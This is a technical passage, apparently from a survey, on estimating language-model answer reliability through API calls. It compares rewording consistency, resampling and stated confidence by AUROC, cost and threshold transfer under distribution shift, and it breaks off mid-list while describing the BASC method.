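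A model converts each question into an internal representation, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in space. Each possible answer has a region of this space, and the model gives the answer whose region contains the point. Rewording the question should move the point a little. If the point is well inside a region, the answer stays the same, but if it is near a decision boundary, the answer may change. Researchers with access to the model's internals can move the point directly, while API users can only reword the question and hope that the point moves a similar distance.

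Even tiny edits can change a model's answer. Tran gives examples in which a typo or a doubled space turned a right answer wrong, although the judge rated the meaning as unchanged. Swapping easily confused words changed about fifty answers on each model tested, but average accuracy barely moved because a similar number of answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

Yang and colleagues use the same picture to connect agreement with the model's hidden probability. Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B. The model's final layer produces a margin $m$, which is positive when it favours A, and gives A the probability

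$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

At temperature zero, the model answers A whenever $m$ is positive, whether the margin is 0.1 or 5. A single answer therefore reveals only the sign of $m$.

Now let each rewording add a random amount $u$ to the margin. This is the projected noise, the part of the point's movement that goes towards or away from the boundary. The model still answers A if $m+u>0$. Suppose that $u$ follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. The probability that $u$ is below any value $v$ is then $F(v)=1/(1+e^{-v})$, and the curve is symmetric, so

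$$\Pr(\text{answer A})=\Pr(u>-m)=1-F(-m)=F(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}=p.$$

The share of rewordings that produce A equals the model's probability for A, which the API doesn't return. With a margin of 2, for example, the model gives A a probability of 88%, so about 880 of 1,000 rewordings would produce A.

The proof covers only questions with two possible answers, though Yang and colleagues expect the result to be informative when two answers are much more likely than the others. The margin in the formula is for the average position of all the rewordings, which may differ from the position of the original question. Also, $p$ is only the model's own probability, so if the model is overconfident, even a perfect estimate of $p$ will be too high.

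#### Wider and narrower noise

The result also requires the noise to have exactly the right width. If its scale is $s$ instead of 1, the agreement rate becomes

$$\Pr(\text{answer A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m/s}}.$$

| Margin | Hidden probability (%) | Agreement, $s=0.5$ (%) | Agreement, $s=1$ (%) | Agreement, $s=2$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60 | 69 | 60 | 55 |
| 2 | 88 | 98 | 88 | 73 |
| 4 | 98 | over 99.9 | 98 | 88 |

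Agreement overstates the hidden probability when the noise is narrow, because answers rarely cross the boundary, and understates it when the noise is wide, because too many do. If the noise scale $s$ is the same for every question, agreement still ranks the questions in order of hidden probability, but the probability that a given threshold represents depends on $s$. An agreement rate of 80% corresponds to a hidden probability of 67% when $s=0.5$ and 94% when $s=2$. A developer who switches from synonyms to expansions, or uses a different model to write the rewordings, should therefore reset the threshold.

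The scale could also vary with the subject. If rewordings move the model's representation further for legal questions than for trivia, a threshold chosen on trivia will be stricter for law than the developer intended. Distribution shift could change the meaning of this score, as it does for other scores, even though this one doesn't use the model's probabilities.

Yang and colleagues had access to Mistral-7B's internal states and found that the noise there was close to logistic for expanded questions. They acknowledge that the width of this distribution is generally unknown, and an API user cannot measure it. In practice, they adjusted the rewording model's temperature between 1.0 and 1.5, choosing the value that best balanced accuracy and calibration. Choosing that value requires questions with known answers.

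The paper also gives a simpler formula for other widths, which approximates agreement as $0.5+(p-0.5)/s$. It works only for probabilities near one-half. With a hidden probability $p$ of 88% and $s=0.5$, it gives an impossible agreement rate of 126%.

Rewordings can also be biased, so that the noise isn't centred on zero. If expansions that mention enzymes lower the right answer's margin from 2 to 0.5 on average, and the noise scale is 1, that answer will recur in only 62% of rewordings instead of 88%. More rewordings of the same kind would not correct this bias.

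### Resampling compared with rewording

Self-consistency keeps the prompt unchanged and gets different answers through random sampling. When the model chooses directly between two answers at temperature $T$, the chance of A is $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$, which is the formula for rewording with $T$ in place of $s$. Resampling at a temperature of 1 therefore estimates the hidden probability without any assumption about rewordings. Yang and colleagues in effect assume that a rewording disturbs the answer exactly as much as sampling at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of zero, resampling gives the same answer every time, so the prompt has to change to reveal any uncertainty.

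The two methods can give different results because resampling uses only one wording. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 98% for the original question and 95%, 10% and 97% for three rewordings. Resampling the original question would almost always produce A, but the second rewording would usually produce B. Now suppose the probabilities are 55%, 60%, 52% and 58%. At temperature 0, all four wordings produce A, so rewording makes the model look certain, but resampling the original question at temperature 1 would produce B 45% of the time.

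A customer who can't set the temperature gets both kinds of variation at once. Yang and colleagues approximate the combined noise as

$$s=\sqrt{s_{\text{sampling}}^2+s_{\text{rewording}}^2}.$$

If both scales are 1, the combined scale is 1.41, and an answer with a hidden probability of 88% recurs about 80% of the time. A threshold chosen at a temperature of zero would then be too strict. The customer can separate the two effects by repeating the original question. If all five repeats agree but only three of five rewordings do, the wording probably caused the disagreement. For a reasoning model, both methods can change the intermediate steps, so the formulas are at best a rough guide.

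Another way to disturb the prompt is to add a misleading hint. Yang and colleagues describe a method from Xiong and colleagues (2023) that adds a phrase such as "I vaguely remember the answer is" followed by a randomly chosen option. The score depends partly on how susceptible the model is to suggestion. Rewording is meant to be neutral between answers, although the enzyme example shows that it can favour one.

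### Matching answers by meaning

Multiple-choice answers are easy to match. Yang and colleagues looked for the first A, B, C or D in the response. Khan and Fu had their models choose from a fixed list of common answers, so they could compare the text directly. But a chatbot might answer "Paris" to one wording and "The capital is Paris" to another, and a direct comparison would count these as different.

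Semantic entropy, which appeared earlier as a score for repeated answers, deals with this by grouping answers that mean the same. As Yang and colleagues summarize it, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) sampled many answers, used a BERT model to sort them into groups, and calculated the entropy of the groups. A common test for putting two answers in one group is that each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" pass this test. "1932" and "March 1932" fail it, because the second implies the first but not the reverse. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the entropy is

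$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c.$$

Suppose five rewordings of a question produce "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital is Paris", "Paris, France" and "Athens". If these count as five different answers, the entropy is $\ln5$, or 1.61. Grouping them by meaning gives shares of 0.8 for Paris and 0.2 for Athens, which lowers the entropy to 0.50. If all five meant the same, it would be zero.

Rephrasing consistency can use the same groups, but it depends only on which answers are grouped with $a_0$. If the original answer was Paris, the score is 0.8, and if it was Athens, the score is 0.2. The entropy is 0.50 in both cases because it measures how much the answers vary, not whether they agree with the one the system is about to return.

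Matching answers by meaning can introduce errors. A loose matcher might group "5 mg" with "50 mg" and hide a dangerous disagreement. If a strict matcher wrongly separates 10% of equivalent answers, a model whose answers are all equivalent will appear consistent only 90% of the time. Asking for a short answer in a fixed format avoids many of these problems.

### How many rewordings to ask

Besides limiting the score to six values, five rewordings are only a small sample of all the ways to ask the question. Let $q$ be the true agreement, the share of all possible rewordings on which the model would repeat its answer. If the rewordings are independent, the chance that at least four of five agree is

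$$5q^4(1-q)+q^5.$$

An answer with a true agreement of 0.6 passes this rule 34% of the time, since $5\times0.6^4\times0.4=0.259$ and $0.6^5=0.078$. An answer with a true agreement of 0.9 fails 8% of the time. The table shows how these error rates change with more rewordings at the same threshold of 0.8. The call counts include one call for the original question, one to write all the rewordings, and one to answer each rewording.

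| Rule | True agreement 0.6, passes (%) | True agreement 0.9, fails (%) | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 34 | 8 | 7 |
| 8 of 10 | 17 | 7 | 12 |
| 16 of 20 | 5 | 4 | 22 |

Whether the system answers or defers remains unpredictable close to the threshold. An answer with a true agreement of 0.8 passes the four-of-five rule 74% of the time. If two users ask the same question and the system writes new rewordings for each, it will answer one and defer the other 39% of the time. This noise makes the score worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but a certified threshold remains valid as long as the calibration cases went through the same procedure with the same number of rewordings.

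The calculation is too optimistic when the rewordings resemble each other. For the boys with the bicycle, Khan and Fu's generator wrote "what is the boy riding on?" twice, and the other three questions were nearly identical. At a temperature of zero, an exact duplicate uses another call without adding information. Asking for all the rewordings in one call can help, because the model can then make each one different from those it has already written.

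Writing each rewording in a separate call would raise the total for five rewordings from 7 calls to 11, and matching free-text answers with a language model can add more. Simple edits to spacing or punctuation can be made without a model, so five of them would take 6 calls. Tran describes padding the text with spaces, line breaks or quotation marks as the most disruptive kind of edit, though the judge found that it always kept the meaning.

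The system can also stop early, because two disagreements or four agreements are enough to decide the outcome under the four-of-five rule. At a true agreement of 0.6, this reduces the average number of reworded questions from 5 to 3.8 without changing any decision. But the calls must run one after another, so the user waits longer.

OpenAI lists GPT-6.1 Sol at \$2 per million input tokens and \$10 per million output tokens. At 300 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens (including reasoning) per question, 1,000 questions cost about \$11. Asking each question six times raises this to about \$64, and having the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna write the rewordings would add less than a dollar. If a human review costs \$4, using the score would have to save 14 reviews per 1,000 questions, without letting more errors through, to cover the extra cost of about \$53.

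## How good is consistency compared with other API signals?

The extra calls are worth paying for only if agreement among answers separates right answers from wrong ones better than cheaper signals, such as the confidence stated with a single answer. Most published comparisons use AUROC and test one set of questions at a time, so they measure how well a score ranks answers to similar questions. They don't show whether a threshold on that score still works when the inputs change.

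### Early results for rewording

Yang and colleagues tested their variant of rewording, which returns the most common of ten answers, on three sets of multiple-choice science questions. They used small open models, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2. The table compares the method's score at temperature zero with the models' own answer probabilities on ARC-Challenge, the harder of two sets of school science questions.

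| Model | AUROC, own probabilities | AUROC, rewording | Accuracy, original question (%) | Accuracy, rewording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.741 | 0.847 | 74.2 | 60.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.621 | 0.687 | 48.3 | 37.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.669 | 0.721 | 50.8 | 44.5 |

Rewording had a higher AUROC than the models' own probabilities in all nine combinations of model and question set. But Yang and colleagues used the test results to pick the best of their four kinds of rewording for each combination (for Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge it was expansion). Rewording also lowered accuracy in eight of the nine. They also calculated the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes, which penalizes wrong answers as well as misplaced confidence. The models' own probabilities had the better Brier score in seven of the nine.

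The paper's main baseline assigns 100% confidence to every answer, so its AUROC is 0.5 for any model and any set of questions. Beating it shows only that agreement carries some information about whether an answer is right.

The AUROCs in the table aren't strictly comparable either, because the two methods return different answers. On 100 questions, Mistral-7B originally made about 26 errors, and with rewording it made about 40. If a rewording garbles a question, the ten answers may scatter, which makes the resulting error easy to spot. Suppose that the 60 right answers outscore the 26 old errors in 74% of pairs and the 14 new errors in every pair. The AUROC is then

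$$\frac{26\times0.74+14\times1}{40}=0.83,$$

close to the 0.847 in the table, although the score is no better than before at finding the original errors. The example is invented, but Yang and colleagues themselves suspect that some rewordings destroy the meaning of the question.

It is safer to keep the original answer and use the rewordings only to score it, as in the five-step procedure described earlier. Mistral-7B's accuracy would then stay at 74.2%, and both scores would be tested on the same errors. Yang and colleagues always returned the most common answer, so their results don't show how much of the gain would remain.

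### Rewording or resampling

Resampling, or asking the same question repeatedly, is simpler than rewording it, so it is a more useful baseline. Yang and colleagues also tested this, with random sampling switched on. For Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, resampling gave an AUROC of 0.600, and adding rewordings raised it to between 0.820 and 0.864. For Llama-2-13B, resampling gave 0.753 and beat all four kinds of rewording with sampling, on all three question sets. Rewording at a temperature of zero did slightly better than resampling on this model, but only with the best kind of rewording for each set.

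Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Mapping from Meaning*, using the same number of answers for each. They asked 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (search engine queries) and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. The table gives the AUROC for twelve answers per question.

| Model | Question set | One wording, 12 times | Six wordings, twice each |
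|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama-2-7B Chat | TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama-2-7B Chat | Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Llama-2-7B Base | TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-2-7B Base | Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |

For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, asking six wordings once each reached 0.849, better than asking one wording twelve times. The base model gained almost nothing from rewording. The chat model is the base model after further training on human preferences, and Cox and colleagues suggest that this training makes answers depend more on the exact wording. If so, repeating one wording hides part of the uncertainty. Their comparison doesn't count the calls needed to write the rewordings.

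The comparison also depends on the sampling temperature. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) proposes a score based on altered inputs. At a temperature of 0.3, this score had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.548 for semantic entropy from repeated answers. At 1.4, the two were nearly level, at 0.795 and 0.773, and degree matrix, another resampling score, reached 0.816. This pattern would be expected if resampling at a low temperature mostly returns the same answer.

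The advantage of rewording mostly disappears on newer models. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with ten samples per question. Two of the question sets were very hard exams, and the third asked the model to infer personal details about a text's writer. With three measures of calibration, this made 36 comparisons between rewording and plain resampling. Rewording was significantly better in three and significantly worse in three, compared with about two significant results in total expected by chance at the 5% level, so there is little sign of a consistent effect in either direction.

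Stated confidence, averaged over several requests, was not significantly better than resampling in any of the 36 comparisons, and on average it was worse. Biéchy and colleagues attribute these results to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and can concentrate its probability on a few of them. Rewording may then fail to change the answer.

These experiments measured calibration, so they do not show which method ranks answers better. Rewording also used more calls than resampling. Cox and colleagues measured ranking, but on models now several generations old. There seems to be no published comparison of how well rewording and resampling rank the answers of current reasoning models at the same total cost.

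### Combining agreement with stated confidence

The most detailed evidence on reasoning models comes from a study of resampling, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 tasks: three in mathematics, eight in science and related subjects, and six in the humanities and other fields. For each question, they collected ten answers with stated confidences, then repeatedly drew samples of one, two, five or eight answers.

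The agreement score was self-consistency, and the stated-confidence score was the mean confidence stated for the answers in the majority. The third score was the unweighted average of these two. The table gives each score's mean AUROC over models and tasks.

| Subject | Score | 1 answer | 2 answers | 5 answers | 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
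| | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Average of both | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Science | Agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Average of both | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | Agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| | Average of both | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

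In all three subject areas, combining stated confidence with agreement across two answers worked better than using either signal alone with eight answers. Stated confidence beat agreement at every sample size, though not on every individual task. On law questions, for example, agreement among eight answers scored 0.668 and stated confidence scored 0.594.

Two answers make agreement a very coarse score, because they either match or differ. If a share $a$ of right answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones come from matching pairs, the AUROC is

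$$0.5+\frac{a-b}{2}.$$

All matching pairs get the same score, as do all non-matching pairs, so an AUROC of 0.706 means that right answers came from matching pairs about 41 percentage points more often than wrong answers did.

Stated confidence can break those ties. If two answers match with a mean confidence of 0.6, the combined score is $(1+0.6)/2=0.80$. If they differ and the returned answer has a confidence of 0.9, the score is $(0.5+0.9)/2=0.70$. As long as stated confidence is at least 0.5, matching pairs never rank below differing ones, and confidence sets the order within each group. The exact weighting hardly affected the AUROC, which fell clearly only when one signal had almost no weight. Combining the signals helped most with few samples and in mathematics, where they were least correlated.

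Much of the average gain in mathematics comes from one of the three tasks, AIME, a set of only 60 competition problems. It counted as much in the average as each of the other two tasks, which have more than 1,300 questions each. With two answers, agreement scored 0.826 on AIME against 0.672 for stated confidence, and the combination reached 0.895. Without AIME, the averages are 0.647 for agreement, 0.765 for stated confidence and 0.816 for both together. The gain from adding agreement to stated confidence then falls from 11 points to 5, which is about the same as in the other subjects.

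#### Long reasoning

Agreement between runs may be a weaker signal for reasoning models because a model can work through several candidate answers and discard most of them before giving its final answer. If every run ends with the same choice, the final answers match even when the choice was close. The model states its confidence after this process, so the stated confidence can still reflect the alternatives.

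Del and colleagues tested this by running gpt-oss-20b with long and with short reasoning, at matched budgets of generated text. On mathematics, physics and psychology questions, agreement ranked answers markedly worse with long reasoning, while stated confidence remained strong. More samples don't always help either. On GSM8K, agreement for Qwen3-30B-A3B had an AUROC of 0.570 with two answers and still only 0.597 with eight. Stated confidence reached 0.777 with eight. (Why a model can repeat the same wrong answer is a separate question.)

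All of these samples came from an unchanged prompt. Rewording the prompt might restore some of the missing disagreement, but Biéchy and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a large effect. This experiment also did not test combining rephrasing consistency with stated confidence.

### Results that favour agreement

In other comparisons, agreement scored well above stated confidence. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He et al., 2025) compared the two on Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner et al., 2025) used Llama 3.2 3B and measured agreement by how similar five answers were in meaning. The table gives the AUROCs.

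| Study | Model | Question set | Stated confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 0.636 | 0.891 |
| | Llama 3 8B | Natural Questions | 0.613 | 0.745 |
| | GPT-4o | GSM8K | 0.663 | 0.824 |
| | GPT-4o | Natural Questions | 0.641 | 0.693 |
| Hobelsberger and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | SQuAD | 0.573 | 0.758 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.793 |

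Nan and colleagues also tested the MATH benchmark, but their table gives identical stated-confidence results for both models, probably because of a copying error.

None of these is a reasoning model like those Del and colleagues tested, which may explain much of the difference. On GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B stated an average confidence of 98.8% but got only 65.1% of the answers right. Nearly every score was close to 100%, so the scores did little to rank the answers, and the AUROC was 0.548. When Hobelsberger and colleagues collected five answers and calculated the majority answer's share of the total stated confidence, the AUROC rose to 0.736. But this compares five answers with one, whereas Del and colleagues gave both signals the same number of answers.

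Combining signals didn't always help. Hobelsberger and colleagues multiplied an uncertainty score based on the model's token probabilities by one based on the differences among its answers. The combined score matched the token-probability score alone on TriviaQA (both 0.841) and was worse on GSM8K (0.786 against 0.838). It is also unavailable to API users who can't get token probabilities.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, covering 24 methods, four models and four question settings. It found no method that was best throughout, but combinations of several signals did well under most conditions, as did methods that make the model compare possible answers. One of these methods asks the model to list several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1, including "none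 of the above" for open questions. This needs only one call and makes it harder for the model to give its first idea 95% without stating the alternatives.

### Asking the model to check its answer

A model can also judge its own answer, as with the P(True) score described earlier. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the chosen option, adjusted for its length, as the baseline.

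On ARC-Challenge, the check raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, the AUROC rose only from 0.593 to 0.667. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a model trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, the check lowered the TruthfulQA AUROC from 0.614 to 0.494, no better than chance. For the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the TruthfulQA AUROC depended on how Phalod phrased the request. It was 0.548 with one prompt and 0.620 with another, compared with a baseline of 0.611.

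The baseline was weak in some of these tests. On TruthfulQA, the option probabilities often did better than the check when they were not adjusted for length. The method also uses the model's internal probability for "true", but an API user may see only the word itself. That gives a score with only two values, so the user would have to repeat the check or ask for a percentage to get a finer score.

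### Training a model to state its confidence

Training can greatly improve stated confidence. An earlier method penalizes a model by the squared difference between its confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In theory, the model minimizes this penalty by stating its true chance of being right, but the trained model kept using a few round numbers.

Low risk targets are hard to meet when a model states its confidence in round numbers. Suppose a model states 100% confidence for 40% of its answers, and 6% of those are wrong. The strictest possible threshold accepts all of those answers, at a risk of 6%. A looser threshold can lower the risk to 5% only if the answers it adds, in which the model is less confident, are wrong less than 5% of the time. Even if all the other answers were right, no threshold could bring the risk below 2.4%.

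Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, compare each confidence with those of other answers instead. Their method, CARE, pools several hundred recent answers and finds the threshold $\tau$ that accepts as many as possible within a given risk. An answer with confidence $c$ then earns

$$(2y-1)\,\text{sign}(c-\tau)\,|c-\tau|^p,$$

where $y$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $p$ controls how much distance from the threshold matters. With $\tau=0.5$ and $p=2$, a right answer at 0.7 earns 0.04 and a wrong one loses 0.04. The method repeats this for several risk levels and adds rewards for using varied numbers.

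For Qwen2.5-7B, average coverage at a 5% risk on three sets of mathematics problems rose from 0.8% with the earlier method to 42.4%, while accuracy stayed at 73.1%. Coverage was no higher than 0.8% with any of the other methods compared for training stated confidence. The area under the risk-coverage curve fell less, from 0.193 to 0.125, because most of the improvement was among the highest scores. All these coverages use the best threshold for each test set.

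The benefit varied between models. For the smaller Gemma 4 E2B, coverage at 5% risk rose from zero to only 0.7% in mathematics, but to 58.2% on HotpotQA. API customers can't normally train a closed model this way, but its vendor could, so a new version of a model may change which signal works best.

### What two, five or ten calls can tell a user

For a reasoning model, the best-supported way to use two calls is to ask the same question twice, request a confidence each time, and average agreement with stated confidence. At the prices in the earlier cost example, the second answer adds about \$11 per 1,000 questions, which is less than three human reviews cost.

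A mismatch between the two answers is more informative than a match. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its two answers match in 90% of the cases where it is right but only 49% of those where it is wrong. These rates give an AUROC of about 0.706, the average for agreement in mathematics. A match then raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 88%, while a mismatch lowers it to 44%.

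A user with five calls can either repeat the question five times or ask it once, use a second call to generate rewordings, and ask three of those. The second option allows only four possible scores, and no evidence from current models shows that it ranks answers better. In Del and colleagues' tests, going from two answers to five improved the combined score by 0.013 to 0.026. The score from agreement alone improved by 0.055 to 0.066, so the extra calls are more useful when the model's stated confidence barely varies.

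Increasing the number of calls to ten helps less again, with the combined score gaining another 0.005 to 0.016 between five answers and eight. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), which covers models that choose and call software tools, reports a similar pattern for larger numbers of samples. Going from 10 samples to 30 raised the AUROC of its best multi-sample score by about 0.01 to 0.03, and 40 samples brought no further improvement.

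Unanimous answers are stronger evidence that the model's answer is stable when there are more calls. If every repeat matches the first answer, one can be 90% confident that the model would give that answer at least 10% of the time with two calls in total, 56% with five and 77% with ten. These figures assume independent repeats of one prompt, and they don't measure how often the model is right.

A user who can afford it could sample ten answers to each of a few hundred labelled questions once, before deployment. Drawing two, five or eight answers from each set of ten, as Del and colleagues did, would show which signal ranks that model's answers best and whether more than two calls per question are worthwhile. The user could then certify a threshold for the chosen signal on separate labelled questions.

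## Does a threshold on consistency hold under shift?

A developer can set a model to answer only when at least four of five rewordings of a question give the original answer, and applying this rule requires no labels. But the developer needs questions with known answers to check whether the rule keeps errors below 10%.

Khan and Fu say that their method needs no held-out validation set, because collecting one could take many calls to a paid model. The consistency score can be computed without one. A threshold could also be set without one if a given level of agreement always came with the same error rate, and their results can be used to check whether it does.

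### The same agreement on three kinds of question

Khan and Fu tested BLIP and ALBEF, with about 200 million parameters each, and BLIP-2, with 11 billion. These models are now several generations old. They answered questions about photographs from three datasets. VQAv2 has ordinary questions like those in the models' training data, OK-VQA has questions that need outside knowledge, and AdVQA has questions that people wrote to make models fail.

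The models' own confidence worked well only on the ordinary questions. After rejecting the 40% of VQAv2 answers with the lowest confidence, BLIP was wrong on 1.6% of the rest. On OK-VQA and AdVQA, Khan and Fu report an error rate of about 40% even after rejecting half of the questions, though the error rates in their detailed tables are 35% for OK-VQA and 40% for AdVQA.

They then checked each answer against up to five generated questions. On all three sets, answers that the model repeated more often were more likely to be right. The next table gives BLIP's error rates at two agreement thresholds. The rates are ranges because the paper lists coverage only at certain levels of risk.

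| Question set | All answers, wrong (%) | At least 4 of 5 agree, wrong (%) | All 5 agree, wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (ordinary) | 16 | 9–10 | 8–9 |
| OK-VQA (outside knowledge) | 52 | 40–45 | 40–45 |
| AdVQA (adversarial) | 57 | 50–55 | 50–55 |

A developer who tested the four-of-five rule on ordinary questions would have expected at most one error in ten answers. On the knowledge questions, the same rule would have produced at least four in ten. The claim that no validation set is needed therefore holds for ranking answers but not for guaranteeing an error rate.

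The rule became more cautious on unfamiliar questions. All five answers agreed on about 40% of OK-VQA questions and, judging by the nearly flat distribution that Khan and Fu describe, on about a sixth of AdVQA questions. But when all five agreed on an AdVQA question, the answer was wrong more than half the time.

The developer could not have fixed this with a stricter threshold, because five out of five is already the maximum. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, describe a similar limit for verbalized confidence. Across 25 combinations of models and datasets, confidence stated as a single number ranked cases surprisingly well but allowed only a handful of usable thresholds. When a score has few levels, it is more likely that no threshold will meet the target after a shift.

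On the knowledge questions, BLIP's confidence seems to have remained a more reliable guide to the error rate than agreement did. Among groups of answers with nearly the same average confidence, about 0.042 on the model's raw scale, the error rate was 16% on VQAv2, 23% on OK-VQA and 45% on AdVQA. The comparison is rough because groups with the same average do not necessarily have the same cut-off, but it agrees with Khan and Fu's observation that BLIP was systematically overconfident on adversarial questions but not on knowledge questions.

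Some of the other results are harder to use. The VQAv2 tables for BLIP and ALBEF are identical in every cell, which is very unlikely for two different models. The numbers match BLIP's accuracy elsewhere in the paper, so the ALBEF table is probably a copy. For BLIP-2, the paper shows only curves.

### What the coverage figures count

In their main evidence for selective prediction, Khan and Fu combine the two signals by keeping only the questions with enough agreement and then applying a confidence threshold to those. At a risk of 20% on OK-VQA, BLIP's coverage rises from 0.25 with no agreement filter to 0.44 when all five answers must agree, which looks like a large improvement.

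The two figures have different denominators, though. Only about 40% of the questions have five agreeing answers, so coverage of the whole set with this filter cannot exceed about 0.40. The paper's coverage for this group reaches 1.0 at higher levels of risk, so the 0.44 must be a share of the fully consistent questions, or about $0.44\times0.40=0.18$ of all questions.

The same correction applies at every level of agreement. Khan and Fu say the remaining 60% of questions are spread roughly equally over the other five levels, so each has about 12%.

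| Agreement required | Questions that pass (%) | Coverage within that group | Coverage of all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.25 | 25 |
| At least 1 of 5 | 88 | 0.30 | 26 |
| At least 2 of 5 | 76 | 0.33 | 25 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 64 | 0.37 | 24 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 52 | 0.38 | 20 |
| 5 of 5 | 40 | 0.44 | 18 |

Requiring full agreement cuts the number of questions the system can answer at this risk by more than a quarter. The filter would break even only if about 57% of the questions were fully consistent. Dropping only the answers that no rewording reproduced may help slightly, but the group sizes are estimates, so a difference between 25% and 26% is too small to trust.

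Any filter that removes more wrong answers than right ones tends to raise coverage among the questions it keeps. Keeping the 40% of questions with the highest confidence would raise coverage to $0.25/0.40$, or about 0.63, without changing which questions the system finally answers. Confidence also ranked the answers better than consistency did in this test. The most confident 40% had an error rate of 30%, compared with 40% to 45% for the fully consistent 40%.

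On AdVQA, requiring full agreement did not help at low risk, even by the paper's own measure. At a risk of 20%, BLIP's coverage was 0.01 at every level of agreement. At a risk of 30%, it was 0.09 without the filter and 0.04 within the fully consistent group. At a risk of 40%, it was 0.51 without the filter, 0.53 with full agreement and 0.61 with at least two matching answers, but the last two figures are again shares of smaller groups.

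Khan and Fu show that confidence and agreement rank the questions differently, since many low-confidence answers were fully consistent. A rule that adds the two scores might therefore beat either one alone. A customer whose API returns no probabilities can't use this kind of confidence score but can still use agreement. On OK-VQA, agreement reduces the error rate from 52% to somewhat over 40%, which is a real improvement but still far from dependable.

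### Moving agreement thresholds between trivia and mathematics

Bakman and colleagues tested seven scores that depend only on how similar a model's answers are to one another. The earlier table showed some of them on trivia questions. The next table shows all seven on GSM8K mathematics questions, with thresholds chosen on either GSM8K or TriviaQA. The numbers are again average recall errors, which measure how far the share of wrong answers caught was from the target, on average.

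| Score | Llama-3-8B, from GSM8K | Llama-3-8B, from TriviaQA | GPT-4o-mini, from GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini, from TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree matrix | 0.024 | 0.160 | 0.024 | 0.130 |
| Degree matrix, for one answer | 0.021 | 0.146 | 0.014 | 0.117 |
| Sum of eigenvalues | 0.024 | 0.185 | 0.023 | 0.157 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.045 | 0.187 | 0.054 | 0.101 |
| Eccentricity | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.028 | 0.061 |
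| Eccentricity, for one answer | 0.022 | 0.085 | 0.021 | 0.061 |
| Self-Detection | 0.096 | 0.116 | 0.089 | 0.099 |

The sum of eigenvalues is roughly the number of different meanings among the answers, and kernel language entropy measures how mixed those meanings are. The "for one answer" versions score a particular answer by its similarity to the others.

The first six scores all start from the similarities between repeated answers to an unchanged prompt and differ mainly in how they turn those similarities into a number. With thresholds from TriviaQA, their errors for Llama range from 0.064 to 0.187. Whether a threshold transfers therefore depends heavily on that calculation, not just on the use of agreement.

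Self-Detection is the only one of the seven that rewords the question. Moving its threshold to the shifted questions added 0.010 to 0.020 to the error, the smallest increase for either model. But its error was already about 0.09 without any shift, so the threshold was equally unreliable on both sets of questions.

A threshold that transfers well by this measure may still be useless for limiting risk. Moving thresholds from search queries to trivia hardly changed the recall errors of most of these seven scores. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) similarly moved certified thresholds from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, and the system answered nothing, even when the calibration data included labelled TriviaQA questions. One can always find a threshold that catches 80% of a model's errors, but a model that is often wrong may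 have no threshold that meets a strict limit on risk.

### Calibrating a model to its own agreement

Developers with no labels can still teach a system to predict how often its model would repeat an answer. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, propose a method called BASC that does this with as few as two responses per question:

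1. Collect questions without answers and sample two responses to each.
2. Record whether the two final answers match.
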